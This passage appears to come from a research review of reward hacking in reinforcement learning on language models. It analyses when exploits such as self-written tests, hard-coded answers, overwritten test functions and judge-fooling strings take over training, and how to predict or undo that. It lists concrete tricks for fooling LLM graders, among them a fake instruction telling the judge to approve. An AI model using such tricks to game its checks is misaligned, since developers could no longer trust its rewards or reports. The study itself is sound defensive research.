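The Reflection Team fitted κη on one run and predicted the reward gains in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on how often the model succeeds within several tries. The test did not cover when exploits take over. The team also used the equation to predict whether misbehaviours such as unnecessary formatting would grow or shrink under a changed reward. The equation's inputs come from a few dozen groups sampled before training, which are enough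 for a common habit but too few for an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses.

### Two loopholes in 325 coding runs

*SimHack* provides the most extensive measurements of when exploits take over. Its dataset contains 325 GRPO runs on programming problems from the site LeetCode, with two Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs add up to about 75,000 training steps and more than 19 million responses. By default, a step uses 16 prompts with 16 responses each, or 256 responses. The reward is

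$$r = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{passes the hidden tests or the loophole check}]$$

In 305 of the runs, the loophole lets the model write its own tests. The model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but it isn't shown the function. If it defines a function with that name, the loophole check runs the model's version. In the other 20 runs, the check uses only the examples printed in the problem, so the model can pass by hard-coding their answers. In these runs, the model is also told to write the most minimal code possible, which makes hard-coding more attractive.

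A correct solution and a successful exploit both earn 3.5 points, so on any single problem the exploit has an advantage only to the extent that the model's honest attempts fail.

*SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the loophole. If a run never reaches that point, the evaluation uses its last step. The detector for self-written tests also counts a correct solution as an exploit if its accompanying tests are harmful, for example because they accept a function that just returns 0. A run can therefore reach onset while some of the counted responses solve the problem.

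The onset of an exploit varies considerably between runs that differ only in random seed. For each of eight training recipes with the larger model, *SimHack* compares the median onset of five runs with that of five other runs of the same recipe. The two medians differ by 23.5% on average. The difference is 9% when easy problems come first and 45% when the problems most prone to exploitation come last. One recipe with a lower learning rate shows no difference, possibly because none of its ten runs reached onset and all were assigned the same last step. Without that recipe, the average is 27%. A single run of each of two recipes is therefore weak evidence that one delays exploits more than the other, unless the difference is large.

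How often a policy exploits a loophole before training does not by itself determine how soon exploitation becomes common. In one comparison, the policy that initially exploited the loophole more often took much longer to reach a 50% exploitation rate. The rarity of the exploit can't explain this, because it would have delayed the other policy more. The policies may differ in how well they solve the problems honestly, or in how easily the exploit spreads from one problem to the next, but the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

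Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 can bring the onset forward, which is consistent with a delay caused by the exploit's rarity. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in 23% of steps with 256 responses but in 64% of steps with 1,024. However, *SimHack* measures onset in steps, and a step with 64 responses per prompt uses four times as many responses as one with 16, so an earlier onset doesn't mean that the exploit emerged after fewer responses. Larger groups are also less likely to be frozen, which would also bring the onset forward.

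Varying the order of the problems comes closer to isolating the effect of the established behaviour, because the starting model and the exploit stay the same. Exploitation began earlier with easy problems first than with many of the other orders. A possible explanation in *SimHack* is that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are scarce and compete less with exploits that the model has already found.

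If this is right, an established behaviour delays the discovery of an exploit by succeeding on the problems in the current batch, and a long record of success on easier problems adds little delay. But the order of the problems also determines when the most exploitable ones appear and how high the learning rate is then, so this result is suggestive at best.

### Forecasting the onset

For each problem, the *SimHack* simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and any other response. It repeatedly draws responses and updates these probabilities by amounts learned from real runs. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model's eight recipes with an average error of 11.3%.

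That is less than half the 23.5% error from using five real runs of the same recipe. The comparison favours the simulator, though, because the simulator averages over 100 simulated runs, while a median of five real runs is noisy even if nothing about the recipe is uncertain. Ranking the recipes correctly is probably more useful in practice, and the simulator also did better at this, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

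The researchers then used the simulator to screen hand-designed orders of the training problems, picked four, and tested them in real runs. The exploit's onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Accuracy without exploits, measured before onset, was about 5% higher in relative terms. Since the real runs came after the selection, this is good evidence that the order of the problems can delay an exploit substantially, but weaker evidence for any particular mechanism.

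In the fitted simulator, reinforcing an exploit on some problems strongly raises its probability on others. The effect is strongest for a grid-colouring problem for which the model wrote a solution that only returned the answers to a few specific inputs. An exploit can therefore become more likely on a problem where the learner has not yet sampled it, which may explain why crowding out protects less in a network than in a bandit.

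### Better choices that no longer produce a signal

*Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) can measure what a committed policy misses, because its problem has few enough arms to try all of them. A language model chooses which of four DNA-analysis tools to run, and a second model, which does not change during training, uses the results to answer a multiple-choice question. Each of the 16 possible sets of tools is an arm, and the researchers looked up the reward of every set for each question. The arm that the policy misses is legitimately better rather than an exploit, so the study tests the same mechanism without a flawed reward.

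If w_v is the total probability of all tool sets with reward v, a group of G samples is frozen with probability

$$\sum_v w_v^{\,G}$$

For groups of six, the average over 3,590 test questions is 0.2% if the policy chooses at random and 20.8% after GRPO training. These figures use a fine-grained reward that also favours smaller tool sets. Under the coarser reward used in training, the trained policy's average is 79.6%.

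Frozen groups are harmless on questions the policy has mastered, but 54% of the frozen probability was on wrong answers. On 6.7% of all questions, the policy's choice led to a wrong answer, another set of tools would have led to the right one, and the samples no longer produced a signal. This looks like finite-horizon lock-in caused by the incumbent. But some of these questions may be less repairable than they seem, because with 16 attempts at a multiple-choice question, one set of tools can yield the right answer by luck, which a policy couldn't learn to predict.

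Liu and colleagues also trained a policy that uses the rewards of all 16 sets in every update. It became even more concentrated than the GRPO policy, so 94% of its groups would have been frozen if it had relied on sampling. Yet it answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. The two methods also use different rewards, so the whole gap can't be attributed to frozen groups.

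A more controlled experiment varied only the number of randomly chosen tool sets that each update could use. Accuracy rose from 49.6% with two sets to 50.5% with four, 51.4% with eight and 52.6% with all 16, which supports the claim that missing samples hold a policy back. Even with every reward available, the update to a neglected arm remains proportional to its probability. The exact method therefore removes the frozen groups, but rare arms still grow slowly.

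### A hidden keyword and an honest task

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) separates the exploit from the honest task more cleanly. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 responses per step.

One set of runs varied only the word. The task was to write a story about an ancient forest, with no further requirements.

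| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half of the responses used it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

No behaviour is strongly established here, so the delay comes from rarity. From "forgotten" to "copper", the starting share falls 25-fold and the delay grows about fourfold. This growth is much smaller than the *Beam Model Technical Report* equation would predict, but larger than the fixed increments of the natural gradient.

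At a starting share of 0.16%, the first "Tuesday" should turn up after about five steps, so most of the 100 steps must have gone into making the word common once the learner had found it. These figures don't support Prime Intellect's conclusion that a search phase dominates the delay for the rarest words. The starting shares are also rough, since 0.16%, 0.31% and 0.47% are what one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses would give. The words differ in more than frequency, too, since "copper" fits easily into a forest story, whereas rewarding "Tuesday" changed what the stories were about.

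Another set of runs used the word "silver" throughout and varied how the open part of the reward scored a list of writing rules. The model saw the same instructions in every run.

| How the rules counted | Score on the rules during training | Steps until half of the responses used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules required | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
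| Any one rule enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Here the exploit is equally rare at the start of each run, so rarity can't explain the differences. The word spread most slowly when the model could still improve at the honest task. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the state of the honest task can delay an exploit. But Prime Intellect reports only one onset for each setting, and onsets vary so much between seeds in *SimHack* that only the contrast between the extremes, 38 and 77 steps, is large enough to take seriously. The onsets for the two tasks with room for improvement differ by 19 steps, while the earlier of the two is only 7 to 11 steps from the onsets for the tasks with a perfect score.

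Prime Intellect explains the pattern as a competition between gradients for a limited amount of information. If the training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, a more specific explanation is that variation in the scores on the rules shrinks the advantage the word gives. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the word, and the word adds 0.1 to the reward. If all eight follow the rules equally well, the response with the word has an advantage of 2.65. If the scores on the rules vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average advantage is about 0.83.

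An established behaviour that always succeeds therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. In *SimHack*, the exploit replaces a correct answer and earns the same reward, so it has no advantage over that behaviour. In the hidden-word setting, the word adds reward on top of a good answer, so once the honest score stops varying, only the word causes differences in reward between responses.

Prime Intellect also tried to prevent the exploit by changing the instructions. With a ban on writing about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64. With permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, it took off at step 51. In a model with 3 billion parameters, "silver" took off at step 53 with the ban and step 66 without it, but did not take off within 100 steps with permission. The ban's mention of metals may have made "silver" more likely from the start, which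 would again be an effect of rarity, but differences of this size could also come from the seeds.

### Exploits that do not spread

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed reward and a secure one grew five times more slowly than the reward itself, and part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

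EleutherAI suspects the cause is that Qwen3 models do not carry a tendency to exploit from one problem to another, although the faster rise in reward would also fit an improving incumbent behaviour. To check this, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 did so in less than 5%. So Qwen3 could find the new exploits but had not learned to look for them unprompted.

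Qwen3 models are not immune to exploits, since many *SimHack* runs reached onset with smaller models from the same family. The results may differ because the loopholes do. In most *SimHack* runs, the same trick works on every problem, so each success reinforces a behaviour that is rewarded everywhere. With EleutherAI's 26 loophole types spread evenly over the problems, only about 10 of the 256 responses per step would face any one type. If reinforcing one type does nothing for the others, the average wait for an exploit of a given type that occurs once in 100,000 responses rises from 390 steps to about 10,000. Weak generalisation between types and the rarity of the exploits are enough to explain EleutherAI's result, which does not show that the honest behaviour held the exploits back.

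Predicting such waits requires estimating how rare an exploit is before it spreads, which proved difficult in a follow-up by EleutherAI. The group taught a GPT-OSS model to exploit by fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning and measured how often exploits appeared during training. To estimate very low rates, it started the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between about 600 and 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits looked accidental. At one checkpoint, 35 of 56 contained no reasoning about exploiting anything, so the added text led toward exploits by a route that the model rarely took. At the first checkpoint, a run with 256 responses per step would draw its first exploit after about 14 steps at the measured rate of 2.9 in 10,000, but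 after 1.3 million steps at the estimated rate.

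## Which exploit takes over first and whether it keeps its place

A flawed judge usually has several flaws, and we can't predict from a list of them which one a policy will exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a small language model as judge. The judge reviewed only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. One run used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, and another used a version of it that they had fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, but after about 450 steps the policy learned to fool it with gibberish or a single symbol. The untuned judge accepted similar answers in tests, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to do so.

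Lyu and colleagues explain more specifically that a policy can exploit a flaw in the judge only if it already produces answers that trigger the flaw. Predicting which exploit will take over therefore requires knowing both the judge's flaws and which answers the policy already produces.

### Fourteen exploits, three doses and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct, but its results were not used in training.

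They tracked 14 patterns of answers that contain no real mathematics, 13 of which come from Huang and colleagues. Five of them matter most in what follows:

- the brace, a lone opening brace
- the opener, which consists of the words "Thought process:" and nothing else
- the authority claim, which says that the model's "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer
- the empty proof, which announces that theorems prove the answer correct and then stops
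- the system notice, a fake instruction telling the judge to approve.

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 exploit patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples (6, 24 or 80). They split the patterns into three groups at random and rotated these doses across three seeds, so each pattern received each dose once. A pattern's dose is therefore unrelated to how readily a judge accepts it.

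The experiment centers on four of the seven judges. Two are the judges that Huang and colleagues compared. The third is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics model that proved the easiest to fool, and the fourth is xVerify-0.5B, which accepts each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. The experiment uses the other three, which have up to 35 billion parameters, to test whether the results carry over to new judges.

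The 36 main runs are 24 core runs (four judges, hard and easy problems, three seeds), nine runs with the other judges on hard problems, and three control runs without planted exploits. Each run lasts 300 steps. Ten more runs test predictions that Lyu and colleagues recorded before training. Four of these mask one pattern, meaning a rule rejects it whatever the judge's verdict. The other six start from policies with only two planted patterns, which together make up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples.

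Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 separate problems twice each. A pattern's onset is the first evaluation at which its share of accepted wrong answers is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level and remains so at the next evaluation. The pattern with the earliest onset is the winner.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the frequency with which the starting policy produces it, multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplied again by the 256 responses in a training step, it gives the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step:

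$$x = 256 \times \text{frequency} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

In one run with two planted patterns, the authority claim took over rather than the empty proof. The policy wrote the authority claim in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, so its exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted the empty proof on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4.

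Twelve main runs ended in exploitation, and in all twelve the pattern with the highest exposure won. For each quantity, the table shows the number of runs in which the winning pattern had the highest value.

| Predictor | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 two-pattern runs | 4 masked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Frequency alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

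In five of the twelve main runs, the winning exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency, but it did have the highest exposure, which is the product of the two. The twelve runs start from only three fine-tuned policies, so they aren't twelve independent tests. Including the two-pattern runs brings the number of starting policies to nine. Exposure correctly predicted every winner for all nine, while acceptance rate did so for two and frequency for four.

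The choice of two-pattern runs also favoured exposure. Lyu and colleagues trained only from policies in which one pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest and this lead held up under resampling. They abandoned one planned pair because its ranking was too uncertain. The six correct predictions therefore show that exposure works as a predictor when one pattern clearly leads.

Exposure has a smaller lead over acceptance rate at the easier task of telling exploited patterns from unexploited ones. If we pick one of each at random from the core runs, the exploited one has the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. Acceptance rate does well here because there are many patterns that the judges almost never accept, and their low acceptance rates are enough to rule them out.

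The judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers was exploited more often. The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned was 97.9% accurate in this study and its original version 93.3%, yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepts the brace on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. Huang and colleagues found success rates of 29.5% and 23.6%, but they averaged over several symbols, which hides this difference. An audit therefore has to test the exact strings that a policy writes. Lyu and colleagues found that a string's acceptance rate can differ from the average for its pattern by up to 67 percentage points.

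These results also limit where a theorem in *Rate or Fate?* applies. The paper's model of GRPO predicts that wrong answers die out whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, but all the judges that the policy exploited meet this condition on ordinary answers. The model assumes that the judge accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, whereas a real policy can move toward the wrong answers that the judge accepts most often. The model also treats a correct answer as an action the policy can choose, but on a hard problem the policy can only choose to attempt it, and the attempt may be wrong.

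### When exploitation begins

For the twelve winners, Lyu and colleagues fitted the onset step t to exposure x:

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

Exploitation starts around step 138 with an exposure of 2 and around step 67 with an exposure of 4. The paper interprets this to mean that exploitation starts after a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses, so a pattern that collects them twice as fast needs half the time.

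The softmax growth equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives nearly the same law without a quota, since it makes the delay inversely proportional to the starting share. It also implies that while a rare pattern's share grows k-fold, the pattern is rewarded at an average of ln(k)/(1 − 1/k) times its starting rate.

We can check this against the rate at which winning patterns collected rewards. At an exposure of 1.92, the lowest at which any pattern in the main runs reached onset, accepted exploits start at 0.75% of responses and have to reach 5.75%. We calculate that the pattern should collect rewards on the way at about 2.3 times its starting rate. At an exposure of 8, the calculated factor is about 1.5. Lyu and colleagues measured factors between 1.2 and 2.6.

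The fit is worse in the two-pattern runs, where the same calculation gives factors of 1.8 to 2.0 but the measured ones were 2.1 to 3.4, and exploitation began at only 62% to 73% of the predicted step. In the ten further runs, all nine correctly predicted winners fell inside their 90% windows, but the windows are wide, running from about half the predicted step to almost double it. Across all patterns, exploited or not, early growth did not correlate with exposure and correlated weakly with acceptance rate. The softmax bandit therefore describes the winners' timing fairly well but is a poor description of how the losers behave.

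Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different influence on timing, the feature's association with answer quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended tasks and added a hidden bonus for one feature per run, such as particular words or self-praise. In the six runs with exploitation, onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. It came later for features that were less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. A feature that tends to accompany good answers could well spread along with them. But the features also differed in how common they were at the start, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of exploitation in two other runs to rarity. Six onsets are too few to separate the effect of initial frequency from that of association with quality.

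Their study also shows that a policy can find an exploit without being able to perform it reliably. After onset, exploitation rose steeply in every run except one, in which the bonus was for a strict output format. When they asked the untrained model for this format directly, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### Hard and easy problems

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight tries. Of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, seven had exploitation only on the hard problems and none had it only on the easy problems.

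Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the group advantage. At the start of training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 21% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

This explanation leaves out the exploits that the judge rejects, which count against the pattern. If q₀ is the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts, the average advantage of a pattern is proportional to

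$$\frac{\text{acceptance rate} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

For a pattern with an acceptance rate of 63%, this is about 1.0 on hard problems and slightly below zero on easy ones. At 90%, it is 1.7 on hard problems and 0.5 on easy ones, so the pattern should still spread on easy problems, but at about a third of the speed. Some of the easy runs may therefore have ended too early for the pattern to spread, or the policy may have become so good at the easy problems that the exploit lost its lead.

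Multiplying this quantity by the pattern's frequency gives a score that also ranks every winner of the main and two-pattern runs first. This score separates exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure does (99.3% against 97.4%), mainly because patterns on easy problems score low.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so they differed in more than difficulty. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Wu and Tang trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their solutions. With medium and hard problems, both models ended up cheating. With easy and medium problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, while the weaker one still cheated. Wu and Tang then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct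 solutions per step could contribute to the update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to cheating. Since only the reinforcement of honest work changed, this is good evidence that honest success holds an exploit back.

### Masking one exploit

For the masked runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated four core runs in which exposure and acceptance rate would predict different winners once one pattern stopped earning reward.

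In two runs, masking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did not stop the original winner from winning again. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each run repeats an earlier one with the same starting policy, judge and seed. In a third run, masking the winner led the pattern with the next-highest exposure to take its place, as predicted.

The prediction for the fourth run was wrong. With the original winner masked, the system notice had the highest exposure, but the authority claim won despite ranking third, with an exposure of 2.04. The judge accepted the system notice on 30% of problems and the starting policy's ordinary responses 26% of the time, so the notice had almost no advantage and its share stayed flat. Exposure is a count of rewarded responses and does not account for the advantage of each one. The score that corrects for this also failed here. It favoured the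 empty proof, whose exposure of 2.15 was close to that of the authority claim.

Masking the exploit that took over first delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) blocked some of the three ways to cheat in a coding task, and the models similarly switched to those that still earned reward. Patching one flaw therefore delays exploitation only briefly if another flaw has nearly the same exposure.

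### Whether one sampled exploit entrenches itself

In a bandit that follows the natural gradient without a baseline, a single lucky draw can determine which action the policy commits to. If that carried over to language models, a policy would be at risk of committing to the first exploit it sampled.

The runs by Lyu and colleagues contradict this. In the main runs, the exploits that took over had appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset. In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepts any answer outside the required box, and the policy began to exploit it after about 300 accepted samples. In one run without planted patterns, which used the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues, the policy wrote five exploits in 76,800 responses and did not adopt any of them.

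Even hundreds of rewards do not always make a pattern spread. On the easy problems, some patterns that did not spread had exposures of up to 9.4 rewards per step, or about 2,800 rewards in 300 steps if their frequency stayed the same. A reward entrenches an exploit only to the extent that the exploit does better than the other responses in its group.

Wu and Tang observed policies that dropped an exploit after sampling it often. From the first step, many responses replaced the test function with one that still contained real tests, which the models' solutions failed. After about ten steps, the models had mostly gone back to solving the problems. From about step 25, they cheated again, this time with a replacement that only printed a message and always passed. This sequence appeared in all five seeds for both models. Frequent sampling had not entrenched the first exploit because it rarely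 earned reward.

Self-reinforcement still operates in these runs. The winning exploits were rewarded more and more often before onset, which is how a pattern in 1% or 2% of responses can take over within 60 steps. But this requires a steady supply of rewarded samples, so a single rewarded sample is not a reason for concern.

### When a second exploit replaces the first

Exposure predicts which exploit the policy adopts first, but not necessarily which one it is using when training ends. The table shows the six runs that had two planted patterns, with each pattern's acceptance rate in brackets.

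| Judge and seed | Winner | Other pattern | Exposures | Onset of winner | Onset of other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seed 0 | Authority claim (61%) | Empty proof (90%) | 3.33 and 1.35 | 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seed 1 | Authority claim (61%) | Empty proof (90%) | 3.37 and 0.89 | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 0 | Brace (69%) | Opener (86%) | 4.33 and 1.46 | 40 | 50 |
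| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 1 | Brace (69%) | Opener (86%) | 4.55 and 1.24 | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seed 0 | Empty proof (90%) | System notice (30%) | 3.23 and 1.43 | 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seed 1 | Empty proof (90%) | System notice (30%) | 3.66 and 1.55 | 50 | None |

In the three runs with a second onset, the other pattern had replaced the winner by step 300.

The group average explains when this can happen. Let A be the winner, with a share w of the samples and an acceptance rate a_A, and let B be a rare rival with an acceptance rate a_B. If the judge accepts the remaining responses at the rate q₀, the average acceptance in a group is about w·a_A + (1 − w)·q₀. As with any arm, B's logit rises on average only if B does better than this:

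$$a_B > w\,a_A + (1-w)\,q_0$$

Early in the run, the winner's share w is close to zero, so B only needs a higher acceptance rate than the ordinary attempts. As w grows, the threshold B must exceed rises toward the winner's own acceptance rate. In the runs won by the authority claim, the threshold rises from 21% at the start to 41% when the winner fills half the samples, and then to 61%. The empty proof's acceptance rate stays above it throughout. In the last two runs of the table, the threshold passes the system notice's acceptance rate once the empty proof fills about 13% of the samples.

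The empty proof (B) can lose ground to the authority claim (A) even while B's logit is rising, because A's logit may be rising faster. When A fills half the samples, its reward is still well above the group average, and under the plain softmax gradient B gains on A only if B already has a share of about 13%. This changes once the ordinary attempts have almost disappeared. If only A and B remain, the problem is a two-armed bandit, so B gains on average whenever the judge accepts it more often than A, though slowly while B is rare.

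The condition also holds when we look at single problems. Both judges in the table decode deterministically, so a given string always gets the same verdict on a given problem. A group with seven copies of A and one of B produces no update if the judge accepts both or neither. B gets an advantage of about +2.5 on problems where only B passes and −2.5 where only A passes. Its average advantage across problems is therefore 2.5 × (a_B − a_A), which is about 0.7 when B is the empty proof and A is the authority claim.

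All six runs in the study that had a second onset fit this account. In each, the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate, and the judge also accepted it more often during the steps between the two onsets.

The second requirement is that the policy still samples B. In the first run in the table, the empty proof had the higher acceptance rate but had dropped out of the policy's outputs, so the authority claim kept its place. Starting frequency doesn't explain this, because the empty proof was more common at the start of this run (0.59%) than at the start of the second (0.39%), where it did take over, 20 steps after the first winner had. The difference between the runs was probably due to chance in the sampling.

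An exploit that is missing from the samples still has some probability under the policy. The run sampled about 61,000 more responses after the winner's onset at step 60. If the probability of the empty proof had fallen to one in a million, it would have had a 6% chance of appearing in any of them. The run therefore ended in finite-horizon lock-in on the weaker of two exploits, and we can't tell from 300 steps how long the lock-in would have lasted.

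Takeovers were less common in the main runs. In six of the twelve runs with exploitation, another pattern had a higher acceptance rate than the winner, but only two of those six had a second onset. In the other four, the better-rewarded pattern had not taken over when the run ended.

In the six two-pattern runs, exposure correctly predicted the first exploit every time but, by our count, the final one only three times. Acceptance rate correctly predicted the first exploit in two runs and the final one in five. Someone who audits a judge before a long run should therefore look at both exposure and acceptance rate.

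The same inequality applies to honest attempts. As long as the reward stays the same, honest attempts that succeed 21% of the time cannot displace an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time, no matter how often the policy tries them.

### Exploits that nobody planted

These results come from one small model, 300 training steps and exploits that the researchers planted. In the main runs, planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The detectors look for only 14 known patterns, and a larger model might find others.

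But exploits can get into fine-tuning data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test. Most of the models did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but after fine-tuning on this data, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, almost never did. In data sets of a fixed size, 10% or 20% cheating examples led to earlier cheating than 5%, as exposure would predict. The dose effect in the study by Lyu and colleagues was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

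One type of exploit also dominated in each of these models. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always cheated by disabling the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning always changed the target number. The starting policy may have determined which exploit became dominant, but the two models also differ in size.

The timing law does not accurately predict the onset of exploits that arise naturally. Even if a judge accepted every exploit that the unmodified policy writes, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, and the formula would predict onset after more than 10,000 steps. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy without planting anything in it, and onset came after only about 450 steps.

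## Whether an exploit can be unlearned after the reward is corrected

Once an exploit dominates the policy, the designer can correct the reward by closing the loophole, so that the exploit earns nothing, or by subtracting a penalty from the exploit's reward. The honest behaviour is then the better arm, but the policy still mostly chooses the exploit. Whether it recovers depends on how often it still samples honest responses and on how the updates change it when it samples the exploit.

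Most of the relevant experiments intervene from the first training step, so they test whether an exploit can be prevented. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Beigi and colleagues tests whether a language model can unlearn an exploit, by correcting the reward after the exploit has spread.

### Recovery under the plain gradient

We calculated what to expect in two idealised cases; these are not published results. The first uses the plain softmax gradient with two arms and no baseline. Suppose the exploit gives a reward of r and the learner, starting from even odds, has drawn it n times in a row. The odds against the honest arm are then about 2ηrn to 1. The designer now corrects the reward, so the exploit gives 0 and the honest arm gives R.

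Drawing the exploit no longer changes anything, because a reward of zero gives no update. The policy stays where it is until the learner draws the honest arm, which takes about 2ηrn rounds on average. That draw divides the odds by about e^(2ηR), so the next wait is shorter by the same factor. Adding up the waits gives

$$2\eta r n\,\big(1 + e^{-2\eta R} + e^{-4\eta R} + \dots\big) = n\cdot\frac{2\eta r}{1-e^{-2\eta R}}$$

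For small learning rates this is about n × r/R. If the honest arm gives as much reward as the exploit used to, undoing the commitment takes about as long as building it. With η = 0.1 and both rewards equal to 1, a streak of 1,000 draws takes about 1,100 rounds to undo. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, it takes about five times as long.

Penalizing the exploit speeds up unlearning. If the exploit's reward is −c, each draw of it lowers its odds by about 2ηc, even if the learner never draws the honest arm. A penalty as large as the old reward roughly halves the recovery time.

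For the natural gradient without a baseline, the choice between closing the loophole and penalising the exploit matters far more. With ηr = 0.1, 100 draws of the exploit push the odds in its favour above 22,000 to 1, so after the loophole closes the learner takes more than 22,000 rounds on average to draw the honest arm once. A penalty equal to the old reward would undo those 100 draws in about 100 more.

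*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) simulates a policy that starts out committed to a zero-reward arm. The bandit has three arms with mean rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy starts with a logit of 10 on one of the zero-reward arms and 0 on the other two arms. The best arm's initial probability is therefore about 1 in 22,000, and each run lasted only 1,000 rounds. Over 150 runs, policies trained with either the sampled plain gradient or the exact gradient learned nothing, even at each method's best settings.

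The alternative method updates only the sampled arm's logit, so its steps do not shrink as the policy nears certainty. Noise in the rewards then moves the policy at random until it escapes the bad arm. Without that noise, this method also failed.

A baseline that still reflects the old reward also helps the policy unlearn the exploit. If the baseline is a running average that gives weight w to the newest reward, it stays above zero for a while after the loophole closes. During that time the exploit has a negative advantage, so each draw of it lowers its odds. The total reduction is about 2ηr/w by the time the baseline decays to zero. With η = 0.1, r = 1 and w = 0.01, the odds fall by about 20, which is more than enough to overcome odds of 10 to 1 but only lowers odds of 1,000 to 1 to about 980 to 1.

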